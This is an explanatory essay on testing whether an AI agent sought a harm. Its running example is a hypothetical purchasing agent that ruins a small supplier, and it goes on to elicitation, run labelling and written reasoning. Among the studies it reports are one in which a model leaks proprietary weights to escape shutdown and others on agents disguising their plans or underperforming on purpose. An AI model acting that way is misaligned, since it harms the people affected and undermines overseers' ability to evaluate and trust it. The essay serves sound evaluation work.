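# When an AI agent fails to pursue a harm because it lacks the skill or was poorly tested

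## The rerouting test and what a failure to reroute can hide

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model connected to software tools, that works through a task over many steps with little supervision. When an agent's work harms someone, the people in charge of it need to know whether the agent was aiming at the harm or whether the harm was a side effect. One way to find out is to block the way the harm came about and see whether the agent reroutes, meaning that it finds another way to the same outcome. Testers tend to take a failure to reroute as a sign that the agent wasn't aiming at the harm. They are often right, but an agent that was aiming at the harm will also fail to reroute if it can't work out a second way to cause it, or if the testers gave it too little chance.

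A hypothetical manufacturer lets an agent run its purchasing. The agent places orders, approves invoices, schedules payments and rates suppliers, with instructions to keep costs down. One supplier is a small firm that sells most of what it makes to this manufacturer. Over several months the agent repeatedly cuts its orders from the firm, until the firm can barely pay its staff. The manufacturer notices and blocks the agent from ordering less than a set amount. The agent could still ruin the firm by paying its invoices late, rejecting deliveries over trivial faults, or posting a rating that scares off other buyers. The rerouting test checks whether the agent does any of these things.

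If it does, the ruin starts to look like a sought harm, meaning one that the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means. If it accepts the minimum order and turns to other business, people usually conclude that the ruin was an incidental harm, meaning one that the agent caused without aiming at it. A test gives a null result when the behaviour being tested for does not appear.

### Why rerouting points to an aim

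The reasoning behind the test is older than AI agents. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) compared two wartime pilots who both want to weaken an enemy by bombing. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the blast will also destroy the school next door, and after worrying about it a great deal, he has concluded that the military gain outweighs it. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends it, because only his plan depends on their deaths. Philosophers mostly use the pair to argue about whether that difference matters morally. In the passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Bratman was interested in the commonsense psychology behind the difference, which is also what a tester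 needs to understand.

On Bratman's account, someone who intends an end, unlike someone who merely expects it, has to settle on means, rule out conflicting plans, and guide their actions towards achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds that these plans are usually partial, so the planner fills them in as circumstances change. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), brought these roles of intention into AI as a formal theory of when an agent may drop a goal. In university course slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) write that agents keep track of whether their intentions are succeeding and are "inclined to try again if their attempts fail".

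Suppose the enemy evacuates the school the night before the raid. Strategic Bomber flies as planned, with some relief. Terror Bomber will look for where the children went or for another school. The same test applies to the purchasing agent. If it was trying to ruin the firm, the minimum order is an obstacle, and it would look for another way to do so, such as paying late. If it was trying to lower costs, the minimum order rules out one saving, and it will look for others, quite possibly with a different supplier.

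None of this requires malice. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that someone can directly intend a harm without desiring it in the everyday sense, and Terror Bomber may well hate what he is doing. The agent might pursue the ruin only because a bankrupt firm sells its machines cheaply. Safety tests often concern instrumental harms like this. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) covers six categories of harm and twelve goals, some as slight as finishing a routine weekly status report. Below, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that its behaviour is organised around bringing that outcome about, whatever the agent may or may not feel.

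Computer scientists have formalized this intuition in two ways. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an agent as intending an outcome if it would not have acted had the act been unable to affect that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, and Sibella is also in danger. Louis intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's, because he would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but would have planted it even if it made no difference to Sibella.

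In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues test whether an agent intended an outcome by imagining it guaranteed and asking whether the agent would still act. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended the payout and did not intend the loss of the car. A rerouting test instead removes one way to reach the outcome.

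They also tried their method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, after giving it the very small, harmless goal of getting a user to say "banana". When the user said "banana" unprompted, the model stopped trying to elicit the word. When the user said "apple" instead, the model persisted despite the setback, praising apples but continuing to hint at a yellow fruit that monkeys love.

Rerouting can also wrongly suggest that an agent was aiming at the harm. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci quotes Bratman as allowing that Strategic Bomber might be just as ready to bomb the school if that were his only bombing option. The two pilots may therefore differ in their options rather than in what they are willing to do, and Di Nucci objects that this leaves the thought experiment badly underdetermined. Similarly, a purchasing agent that only wanted savings may start paying late once it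 can no longer cut orders, because holding on to cash also saves money. It has rerouted to save money, but the firm still goes under. Giving the firm a damaging rating would be better evidence that the agent was aiming at the harm, since the rating saves nothing. Blocking the cuts with a minimum order can even create that aim, because if the minimum binds only while the firm exists, a cost-cutting agent now has a reason to want the firm gone.

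A change in the situation can also alter an agent's behaviour in less obvious ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read naively, their definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives, and refused once the user already knew how. They offer two better explanations: the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, or it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A notice about a minimum order could similarly affect the agent's behaviour by indicating that its employer cares about the firm.

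### Why the inference does not run backwards

Stated as a conditional, the claim behind the test is: if the agent wants the harm and is able to find another route, it reroutes. Write W for the want, A for the ability and R for rerouting, and the claim is

(W and A) → R.

Now suppose the tester sees no rerouting. What follows is

not R → (not W or not A).

When an agent does not reroute, either it does not want the harm or it cannot find another route. To conclude that it did not want the harm, the tester must separately establish that it could have found another route. This step is easy to skip because an agent that does not want the harm and an agent that is stumped can leave much the same record.

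Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention that follows from an agent's own beliefs and utilities from the intention an observer infers from changes in its behaviour. They proved that the two coincide under two strong conditions: the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it picks the course of action with the highest expected utility under every change to its environment, and it prefers its original course to the alternative only when that course is strictly better. An agent that wants the firm ruined but fails to think of paying late, when that option is open and its downsides are acceptable, is not robustly optimal. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases that matter here. Ward and colleagues say GPT-4 was arguably close enough to the ideal, given how widely it adapts. That seems fair for a chat about breakfast, but it is a much shakier assumption for a plan that runs over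 weeks of invoices.

The backward inference is sometimes sound. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, by default at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, and Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin had not been its aim. The conclusion is convincing because changing course at that point takes almost no skill. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course when the coin was put in front of it, so nothing about the game prevented the first agent from doing the same. A tester of the purchasing agent usually has to work to get evidence this clear.

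The work distinguishes capability, which is what a system can reliably do when its behaviour is directed at doing it, from propensity, which is how readily it does something when it could do otherwise. A rerouting test is supposed to measure propensity, but a system that is unable to reroute produces the same null result as one that is able to but not inclined to.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully a model uses its skill separately from how much skill it has, which they say earlier work failed to do. They had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely, and also tested each part of the job by itself. Their score is the model's improvement over random on the whole task, divided by the improvement it would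 have achieved had it used all the skill it showed on the parts. A model that uses all its skill scores 1 even if it builds a poor tower, and one that uses only part of its skill scores less, however skilled it is.

Most of the models scored below 1. They often took too few measurements, although most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when given only that task. Urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from spring 2025, so the size of the shortfall is weak evidence about current ones. The result is still relevant because the goal was harmless and openly assigned, so reluctance to do harm can't explain the shortfall. A model can have a goal and the skill to achieve it, and still not apply that skill to the goal. The conditional above is therefore too strong. A more accurate version is that an agent that wants the harm and can find another route will often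 reroute under conditions that bring out its ability.

### Three explanations for the same null result

If the purchasing agent accepts the minimum order and leaves the small firm alone, the simplest explanation is that ruining the firm was never its goal. On this explanation, the agent was only trying to cut costs, and it had no reason to harm the firm once cutting costs no longer did so.

An agent that wanted the ruin as only one of several reasons for acting is a borderline case. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if she could have only one of the three. Likewise, an agent's desire for the ruin may be strong enough to tip a decision about orders but too weak to justify a detour. That agent still sought the harm, and its failure to reroute shows at most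 that the desire was weak.

An agent that fails to reroute may still have wanted the harm but lacked the skill to cause it another way. It may not have realized that late payment could lead to insolvency. It may have realized this but forgotten it forty steps later, or made a workable plan but misused the payment tool. It may also have wrongly concluded that no other way was left and given up. The philosopher Donald Davidson held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible. On that view, an agent that gives up because it can't think of another way really does lose the intention, but whatever made the outcome attractive remains.

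Failure in any of these forms is not evidence against the aim. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes someone playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, who hits the first target and misses the second. The player was trying equally hard at both, and the miss does not show otherwise. This explanation matters to the manufacturer because an agent's skill can change. If the company moves the same agent to a stronger model that shares the aim, the agent may find the second route even though no one has changed its instructions.

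The remaining explanation is that the agent had both the motivation and the skill, but the test was too weak to show them. A model's performance depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Everitt and colleagues built theirs with LangChain, a toolkit for turning language models into agents. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these frequently invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Counting those attempts as failures would have produced scores that reflected a bad fit between the model and the set-up.

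Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or training. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model well short of what it could do with reasonable further effort. In the purchasing case, testers could under-elicit the agent by giving it no access to the payment schedule, using a prompt that leaves no room for planning, or basing their verdict on a single run, meaning one complete attempt by the agent in the test scenario.

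An agent may also stay off the second route because something deters it, it recognises the test, or it is deliberately holding back, and those explanations need other evidence.

### The order of the steps

To distinguish between the three explanations, a tester should start with the steps that take the least effort and use the result of each to decide how much of the next is necessary.

1. Find where the attempt stopped. The record of a run, called its trajectory, may show that the agent never considered late payment, that it considered and dropped the idea, or that it tried and the payment tool returned an error. Each calls for a different next move.
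2. Check that the agent could have found another route. The tool for this is a matched harmless task, which needs the same steps but has an acceptable goal. The tester might ask the agent to keep a struggling supplier afloat, block larger orders, and see whether it thinks of paying early. If it cannot manage that, its failure to think of paying late is poor evidence about what it wants, and a test that needs less planning may be more use.
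3. Raise performance. Better prompts, better tools and a larger computing budget come before fine-tuning, which is further training of the model and costs more.
4. Keep the aim unchanged while doing so. This is a check on every change made in step 3. A prompt that urges the agent to get results at any price may supply the very want that the test was looking for.
5. Decide how many attempts are enough. An agent that reroutes in one run out of fifty will usually look harmless in five. The number has to come after the improvements to the set-up, because they change how often the behaviour appears.
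6. State what the null result supports. That depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it shows the behaviour if the agent does want the outcome, and the earlier steps are what allow a tester to estimate it.

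## Finding where the attempt stopped

Suppose the manufacturer runs its purchasing agent fifty times with the minimum order in place, and the small firm survives every run. The harm rate, the share of runs that end in the harm, is zero. In some runs the agent may have considered paying late and decided against it. In others it may have got stuck resubmitting the same order, or scheduled late payments but failed because the payment tool rejected the dates. The harm rate counts all of these runs the same way, although an agent that scheduled late payments did reroute.

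### Why a single harm rate is not enough

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a harm rate can mislead, using agents that operate a phone. In their example, a user asks for a song, but the download requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to check with the user, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. The agent can also leave the page or tap something irrelevant, which costs the user nothing but is no sign of good judgement. They collected 700 such moments from more than 130 apps and asked eight models for the next action.

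When AutoGLM 9B, a small model, did something relevant, it chose the unsafe action a third of the time, compared with about one time in seven for Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all cases, AutoGLM looks slightly safer, with a harm rate of 9.5% against Gemini's 10.4%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing useful in the remaining 71.5%, while Gemini took the safe action in 62.0%.

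Tang and colleagues treat the useless actions as a sign of inability, and they have some evidence for this, since such actions became more common when they removed the screenshot. Their test is also easy to complete, because the risky choice is already on the screen and the model only has to make the next move. An agent that reroutes has to reach that point by itself and can stall in many more places on the way.

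### The steps of a run

For a rerouting test to register a sought harm, five things have to happen.

1. The agent notices the block. The purchasing agent has to take in that the system will not accept orders below the minimum.
2. It sees that the outcome is still reachable. Here that means connecting late payment with the firm's shortage of cash.
3. It forms a plan, such as which invoices to delay and for how long.
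4. It carries the plan out, with the right tool and valid dates, perhaps over several weeks.
5. The tester records the result correctly. If the run ends before the payments fall due, or if the person reading the record takes them for ordinary cash management, a successful rerouting goes down as a null result.

Weak models often stop near the top of this list. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed attempts at tasks in which the agent had to work out the true requirements from evidence. Small, openly available Qwen and Gemma models made 18 of those attempts, and 14 of the 18 ended with the agent repeating an identical call or filling its memory by rereading the same material. The near-zero scores of those models don't show how they would have handled the requirements.

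In 21 of the 100 failures in the same audit, the agent ran a check that printed the violation but never made an edit to fix it in any of its four submissions. So in the first step, a tester who finds the minimum-order notice in the trajectory knows only that the notice reached the agent. The tester can judge whether the agent took it in from what the agent did next.

Some of the search can be automated. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026), the researchers logged whether each agent had read an expected file and whether its final output named that file. A similar check could record whether the purchasing agent opened the payment schedule. If it didn't, it is unlikely to have had a workable plan for paying late. For longer records, *AgentRx* (2026) describes a language model that reads the whole trajectory, picks the step where the run failed and classifies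 the failure. Its categories separate policy refusals and outside obstacles, such as a login page, from planning and execution errors.

Knowing where a run stopped is not enough to know why it stopped. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) sorts failed runs by stage, with labels that separate an agent that never asked for a fact from one that asked and got no useful answer, but don't show whether the agent asked badly or the other party replied badly. If the purchasing agent asks the accounts department for payment dates and hears nothing, the run stops at the planning step even though the agent's planning wasn't at fault.

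### Labelling a null run

Some runs should get no label. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leaves a run unscored when a connection or server fault spoils it, rather than counting it as a refusal or successful restraint. The paper also reports what share of the planned runs could be scored. Invalid tool calls and budgets wasted by the agent still count as the agent's failures. A rerouting test should make the same distinction, because a server fault is not evidence of what the agent wanted.

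Each of the other runs in which the harm did not occur can take one of four labels. The tester should use the first label in the table that fits.

| Label | What happened in the run | What it suggests about the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | The agent tried a second harmful route and didn't succeed | Evidence for the aim |
| Refusal | The agent identified a second harmful route and declined it | Evidence against, unless something deterred it |
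| Harmless alternative | The agent dealt with the block in an acceptable way, such as getting quotes from other suppliers | Some evidence against, but weak if it never saw the harmful route |
| No decision reached | The agent looped, stopped early or never found the relevant facts | Almost nothing |

The order matters when a run fits two labels. An agent might schedule late payments, have the tool reject them, and then write that it will leave the supplier alone. A tester who labels the run by its ending will call this a refusal. But the agent looked for a second route and tried to use it, which is the behaviour the test was looking for, so the run is a failed attempt and doesn't belong among the null results at all. (Late payment also saves money, so even here the tester has to ask which of the two the agent was after.)

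Labelling a run a refusal also requires positive evidence. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* applies this rule to the related question of whether safety training makes security agents hold back. A low success rate counts as evidence of holding back only if the record contains a refusal, a suppressed action or an omission at a particular phase. To check their labels, the researchers had two language models label the same runs separately, without seeing the original label or which version of the agent had produced the run. This blinding is worth copying because a reviewer who already suspects an agent will more readily find attempts.

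### How undecided runs can pass for refusals

The clearest numbers on undecided runs come from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, by Brandon Jaipersaud and Elliot Creager. They study what they call goal-harm conflicts, in which the experimenters assign the model a goal that it can keep only by doing something harmful. In one conflict, the model's goal is to escape a ten-minute shutdown, which it can do only by sending a company's proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. The experimenters paired 14 goals, two of them borrowed from earlier safety tests, with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. As in a rerouting test, the model has to notice the problem, see a way to the outcome and act on it, although nobody blocks a route halfway through.

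Jaipersaud and Creager tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the conflicts in formats that ranged from a bare question to a simulated office mailbox. In the simplest format, the model read a few lines and answered with a single letter, and they measured its preference by the probability it gave each letter. They had separately scored the importance of each goal and the severity of each harm, and the two scores together explained 56% of the variation in its preferences on conflicts not used in the fitting. When they wrote the letter for the harmful option into the transcript as the model's answer, its next tool call was harmful about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after the letter for refusing.

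With more context, the model's answers varied with the response format. For 94 of the conflicts, the model was given short fictional scenarios containing all the relevant facts. The average probability of harm was .375 when it answered with a letter. It took the harmful action at a rate of .478 when it described its next step in a sentence, and .738 when it had to issue a tool call. Its answers varied even more in the conflict over model weights. There, it gave the harmful letter a probability below one in a thousand, so a tester who had used only the letter format would have reported a firm refusal. But it chose the harmful action in all ten of its sentences and all ten of its tool calls.

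The mailbox format is the closest to a real test of an agent. Each mailbox holds eight messages, with the facts of the conflict spread over several of them. The harmful action needs identifiers that appear only in the message texts. The agent can refuse by closing the task with the status "declined". Jaipersaud and Creager built three versions:

- In the first, the messages are already open, and a note describes the harmful action as "the only available way to preserve the assigned objective".
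- In the second, the messages are open but there is no note, so the agent has to infer which action would save its goal.
- In the third, the messages are closed, so the agent has to find the facts before it can infer anything.

They ran each conflict twenty times in each version, for 1,880 runs per version. A language model judge labelled each run as harmful, a refusal or neither.

Write N for the number of runs, H for the harmful ones and C for the refusals. Then

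H / N = (H + C) / N × H / (H + C)

or in words,

harmful rate = share of runs reaching a decision × harmful share of those runs.

The equation holds for any test because H + C cancels. It is useful because the rate on the left can be low for two different reasons. The table gives the three quantities for each version of the mailbox. The two factors for the second and third versions are calculated from the differences Jaipersaud and Creager report.

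| Version | Reached a decision | Harmful share of those | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and harmful action stated | .768 | .590 | .453 |
| Facts stated, action to be inferred | .585 | .434 | .254 |
| Facts to be retrieved as well | .158 | .176 | .028 |

The harm rate of .028 in the last row counts all runs, including the 84% that reached no decision. In the 16% that did reach one, the model chose the harm about 18% of the time (.028 / .16). Refusals made up only 13% of all runs in this version, compared with about 31% when everything was stated, so the harm rate fell even though the model refused less often.

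The harmful rate fell by a factor of about 16 from the first version to the last, and undecided runs explain only part of that fall. Fewer decisions account for a factor of about 4.9, and a lower harmful share accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. If the harmful share had stayed at .59, the last version would have had a harmful rate of about .09, more than three times the observed rate. A tester who compares environments therefore has to compare the harmful share as well as the number of decisions.

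The reason the harmful share fell is less clear. The note in the first version may have nudged the model towards the harm as well as informing it. In the last version, the decided runs are those in which the agent read enough to face a decision, and an agent that reads more carefully may also be more likely to see why the action is harmful. The mix of conflicts also changed, because 25 of the 94 produced no decided runs in that version and dropped out of the calculation.

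For the same reasons, we can't apply the .18 to the undecided runs or treat them as evidence that the agent secretly wanted to cause harm. With a more able agent, the rate could have stayed at .028, if none of those runs ended in harm, or risen as high as .87, if all of them did. The results alone can't narrow that range. In one undecided run from the model-weights conflict, the agent listed the eight messages, opened one about a security contact, and closed the task as needing no action. It didn't open the listed message about the adverse finding that would take it offline. The agent stopped before it knew it had a choice to make, so we can't infer from this run what it would have chosen.

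More time would probably not have helped. Jaipersaud and Creager capped runs at 16 tool calls, and only 15 of the 1,880 runs in the last version reached the cap. In nearly all the others, the agent ended the run itself. Models also do badly at harmless tasks when they have to discover the facts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding a goal square in a partly hidden maze, a task they had no apparent reason to avoid. The models kept doubling back and walking towards dead ends they had already seen, and their reasoning focused on the next step and ignored the earlier ones. This was true even of GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025.

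A tester would need to change two of the mailbox study's labelling choices for a rerouting test. The label "neither" covers agents that found a harmless way out, agents that passed the problem to a person, and agents that never got that far, and the tester needs to separate these. The judge also labelled each run by its final decision, so an early attempt at the harm followed by a refusal counted as a refusal. That convention is reasonable for Jaipersaud and Creager's purposes, but in a rerouting test it could hide the most informative runs, in which the agent tried the harm, met an obstacle and only then gave up.

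Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct dates from 2024, and a current agent would probably open all eight messages, so the 84% is a poor guide to today's models. The prompt assigned the goals, so the results don't apply to aims that a model brings with it. The judge also made mistakes. One of the two authors labelled 30 runs without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets matched on 25. Agreement was worst in the middle version, at 6 out of 10, and in three of the five disagreements the judge had labelled a polite request as a threat. The .254 may therefore be somewhat too high. Only three of the 30 runs were refusals, so that label went almost unchecked, although the harmful share depends on it. The calculation at the end covers how judge errors affect a final verdict. When the analysis allowed for a different choice of goals and harms, the fall in the number of decisions held up, but the fall in the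 harmful share could have been zero.

### Using written reasoning to tell a mistake from a plan

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and that is often the only place where a tester can find a route the agent considered and dropped. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this written reasoning to separate planned harms from mistakes. They studied agents that operate a computer, and reworded harmless requests, keeping them harmless, until the agent did some damage. An agent makes a mistake, in their sense, when it knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. In a planned harm, the agent's reasoning works towards the harmful action. In their main example, a user asks for an account with restricted access. The agent wrongly takes the task to include turning on password login for the whole system, and does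 so, which makes the system easier to attack.

Three annotators reviewed 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged as harmful, and by majority vote they upheld the flag in 79.5% of them. Finally, they judged whether the agent had deliberately planned the harm. They were unanimous on this in 99% of runs, compared with 81% on whether the behaviour was really harmful. People who read the same reasoning seem to agree about whether it contains a plan. But the guidelines set a low bar, counting any reasoning that suggested deliberate action towards the harmful behaviour.

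Evaluators can classify a null run by the same kind of reading. If the purchasing agent writes that it will pay on time because paying late would bankrupt the supplier, the run is a refusal. If it goes straight from the minimum order to asking other suppliers for quotes, it has taken a harmless alternative and may never have thought of another way to hurt the firm. If it plans a schedule of late payments and then sends the payment tool a malformed request, it has made a failed attempt.

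However, an agent can plan an action without seeking the harm it causes. The agent that turned on password login meant to change the setting, but nothing in the example suggests that it wanted a weaker system. Jones and colleagues count this as a failure of goal alignment, which makes sense because they want to find faults that greater skill won't fix. But a tester who used the same rule to identify an agent's aims would count too many harms as sought. For the purchasing agent, the tester would check whether its reasoning treats the firm's ruin as a goal or mentions only the cash that late payment would save.

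An agent's written reasoning can also leave out what matters. Jones and colleagues call it an "imperfect proxy", and cite research finding that models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer, and that a model may disguise its plans. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than an explicit statement. An agent with the goal of ruining the firm, but no way to do it, might write only that it accepts the minimum order. An agent that knows someone reads its reasoning could also write an explicit refusal for show.

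Some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, provide no reasoning. Jones and colleagues had to judge Operator by its actions and the resulting screens, using a stronger model to summarise the runs. This evidence was enough to establish that damage had occurred, but it is much less useful for telling a mistake from a deliberate act, because a wrong click looks the same in both cases.

### Looking inside the model

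A tester who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Arghal and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through fully visible mazes towards a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to reconstruct the model's own map of the maze. Then they compared each move with the best moves on the real maze and on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. An agent that was trying to reach the square with a poor map would make errors like these, so its failure to get there is weak evidence that it wasn't trying.

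Behaviour alone was also misleading in the other direction. When Arghal and colleagues left a useless key in a maze with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had simply learned to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer might conclude that it wanted the key.

A useful probe for the purchasing agent would detect whether the agent represents late payment as a danger to the firm. If it doesn't, the tester can learn very little about its aim from its failure to pay late. But training a probe takes many examples with known answers, which are easy to generate for the squares of a maze and much harder to get for beliefs about a supplier's solvency.

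Even in the maze the evidence was rough. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real maze but only 82.5% were right on the reconstructed map, the opposite of what we would expect if the model used that map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by forcing the map to show only one position each for the agent and the goal. There are also only four possible moves, so some wrong moves will fit a distorted map by chance. The maps' accuracy also depended on when they were read, falling from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

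The more serious problem is that a probe can find information that the model isn't using. Arghal and colleagues tried to move the agent or the goal on the model's internal map by editing its activations. Editing a single layer, at the kind of text position the probes read, did not change what the model did. Its moves changed only when they edited every layer at once at certain other positions. So a tester who found the idea of late payment in the purchasing agent's activations would still have to find out whether the agent had used it in deciding what to do.

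## Checking that the agent could have found another route

A record of where an attempt stopped doesn't show whether the agent could have gone further. If the purchasing agent never scheduled a late payment, the tester has to find out what it would have done if it had been trying to.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have explained human abilities with a conditional. For example, a person can swim if she would swim were she to try. Similarly, a language model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. The conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks each word from the model's predictions.

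The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes, and "some set of conditions" means that a model doesn't lose a capability just because it got a bad prompt. The clause about trying rules out success by coincidence. A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but this doesn't show that it can add.

In the minimal sense of "trying" used here, an output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains it better than any other aim does. A tester can check this by changing the input. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the purchasing agent is trying to keep the small firm solvent, it should pay sooner when the firm's bank balance is lower, regardless of whether the firm makes hinges or brackets. The tester excludes the runs that fail this check and calculates the success rate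 for the rest. That rate is unreliable if only a few runs remain.

The check isn't conclusive. An agent may react to the bank balance for some other reason, such as a worry about paying a firm that is about to go out of business, and any list of changes will fit several possible aims. The account itself also has trouble with an extreme case. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try a certain harmful act, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can do it. Real safety training is much less thorough. It mostly changes how often a model tries something harmful and has less effect on how well the model does when it tries, so a model with a very low harm rate may be fully capable of the harm.

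Applying the account directly to the rerouting test is circular. To learn whether the agent could have rerouted, the tester would have to look at runs in which it was trying to ruin the firm, but the test was meant to find out whether it ever tries to do that. The tester can avoid this problem by measuring the same skill on a task that the agent has an acceptable reason to attempt.

### Building a matched harmless task

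The simplest matched task is the one suggested earlier, keeping a struggling supplier in business by paying early. It uses the right tool but in the opposite direction, with a maximum order instead of a minimum.

A closer match keeps the minimum order. Suppose the firm's owner wants to stay in a small-business tax scheme that limits yearly receipts and counts money when it arrives. She asks the manufacturer to help keep her receipts under the limit, and the manufacturer gives the agent that goal. The agent has been cutting orders. The minimum order stops it from cutting further, but it can still reach the goal by paying some invoices after the year ends.

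| | Harm test | Matched harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The suspected one, ruining the firm | Keeping the firm's receipts under the limit, at the owner's request |
| First route | Smaller orders | Smaller orders |
| Block | Minimum order | The same minimum order, announced at the same point |
| Fact the agent needs | The firm is short of cash | The firm is close to the limit |
| Where the fact is | In one of the owner's messages | In a message of the same length, in the same place |
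| Second route | Paying late | Paying after the year ends |
| Steps after the block | Read the message, open the payment schedule, choose invoices, enter new dates, leave them in place | The same five |

Both runs should start from the same history of shrinking orders and have the same computing budget. The harmless prompt must not mention payments, because the tester most needs to measure whether the agent can connect payments with the goal.

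The harm requires knowing that a firm without cash can go out of business. The tax task doesn't test this, but the task of keeping a supplier in business does, so both are worth running. An agent that passes the tax task but fails the supplier task can use the payment tool but may not understand insolvency.

To check that two tasks are equally hard, a tester can borrow a method from Arghal and colleagues, who studied a model finding its way through mazes. They reflected, rotated and transposed each maze, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the maze's size, the density of its walls and the length of its shortest path, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. For the purchasing agent, the tester can change the firm's name, the invoice numbers and the order of the messages. If the agent's success rate changes a lot, the score depends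 on details unrelated to the skill.

Real differences in difficulty had a large effect in the same study. The share of correct moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the mazes with the most walls. A harmless task that is two steps shorter than the harm test could therefore make an agent look much more capable of the harm than it is.

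### What can break the match

Tasks with the same structure can still differ in ways that affect the agent's behavior. Arghal and colleagues built a maze with two equally short paths, put a useless key on one of them, and compared it with an identical maze that had no key. In the maze with the key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the maze without it. The year-end in the tax task's goal may also act as a hint, because it draws attention to dates and so makes the agent more likely to think of payment dates. The tester could add an equally prominent date to the harm test.

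It is harder to make the two tasks equally familiar to the model. Business writing is full of advice about paying small suppliers promptly, so a model may recall early payment as a way to help a firm without having to work it out. Its training data probably contains less about ruining a firm through its invoices. In that case, success on the harmless task overstates what the agent could have done in the harm test.

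The stakes differ too, so an agent may double-check its work or ask a person when a firm's survival is in question, and do neither over a tax limit. An agent trying to ruin the firm may also need to hide its actions, which adds steps that no harmless task has. Finally, the prompt includes the harmless goal but not the suspected one, and agents may well search harder for ways to reach a goal they have been given.

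Refusals can spoil either task. In the harm test, an agent may refuse as soon as it sees that the firm is in trouble, before it has searched for anything. This refusal is useful evidence about the agent's aim, but it leaves its ability to search untested. In the harmless task, an agent may refuse to hold back money from a small business even though the owner asked it to. A tester who counts those refusals as failures will conclude that the agent lacks a skill it may well have.

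Clinical psychologists have the same problem with memory tests. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains that a low score can come from a real impairment, poor concentration, a refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance. Neuropsychologists therefore use separate indicators to decide whether the score reflects the person's ability. One is a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of them right by guessing, and a score far below half is hard to reach without knowing the answers.

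The same indicator would work for the purchasing agent. The tester could write twenty questions, each describing a firm and two payment dates and asking which date would leave the firm shorter of cash. An agent that guessed would get three or fewer right only about once in 800 tests. If the agent scores that badly, it very probably either knows the answers and is avoiding them or has consistently misread the question. We would expect an agent that doesn't know the answers to score near ten, although one that was underperforming carefully could do the same.

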